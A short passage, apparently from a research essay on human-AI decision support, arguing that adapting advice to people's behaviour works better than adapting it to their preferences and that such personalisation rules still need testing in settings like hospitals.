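Adapting to people's behaviour looks more promising than adapting to their preferences. In the alien prescription task, people who over-relied on the advice answered more accurately when it was adjusted for them. In the bike study, however, charts based on people's ratings worked no better than random ones.

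Personalisation still needs general principles. A rule such as "Delay the advice for anyone who accepts two wrong suggestions" is itself a principle, with a task, an outcome and a prediction that could fail. A hospital would need to know whether a rule developed with lay people and imaginary patients works for its doctors. It would also need to consider how colleagues discuss a case when each has seen a different explanation.
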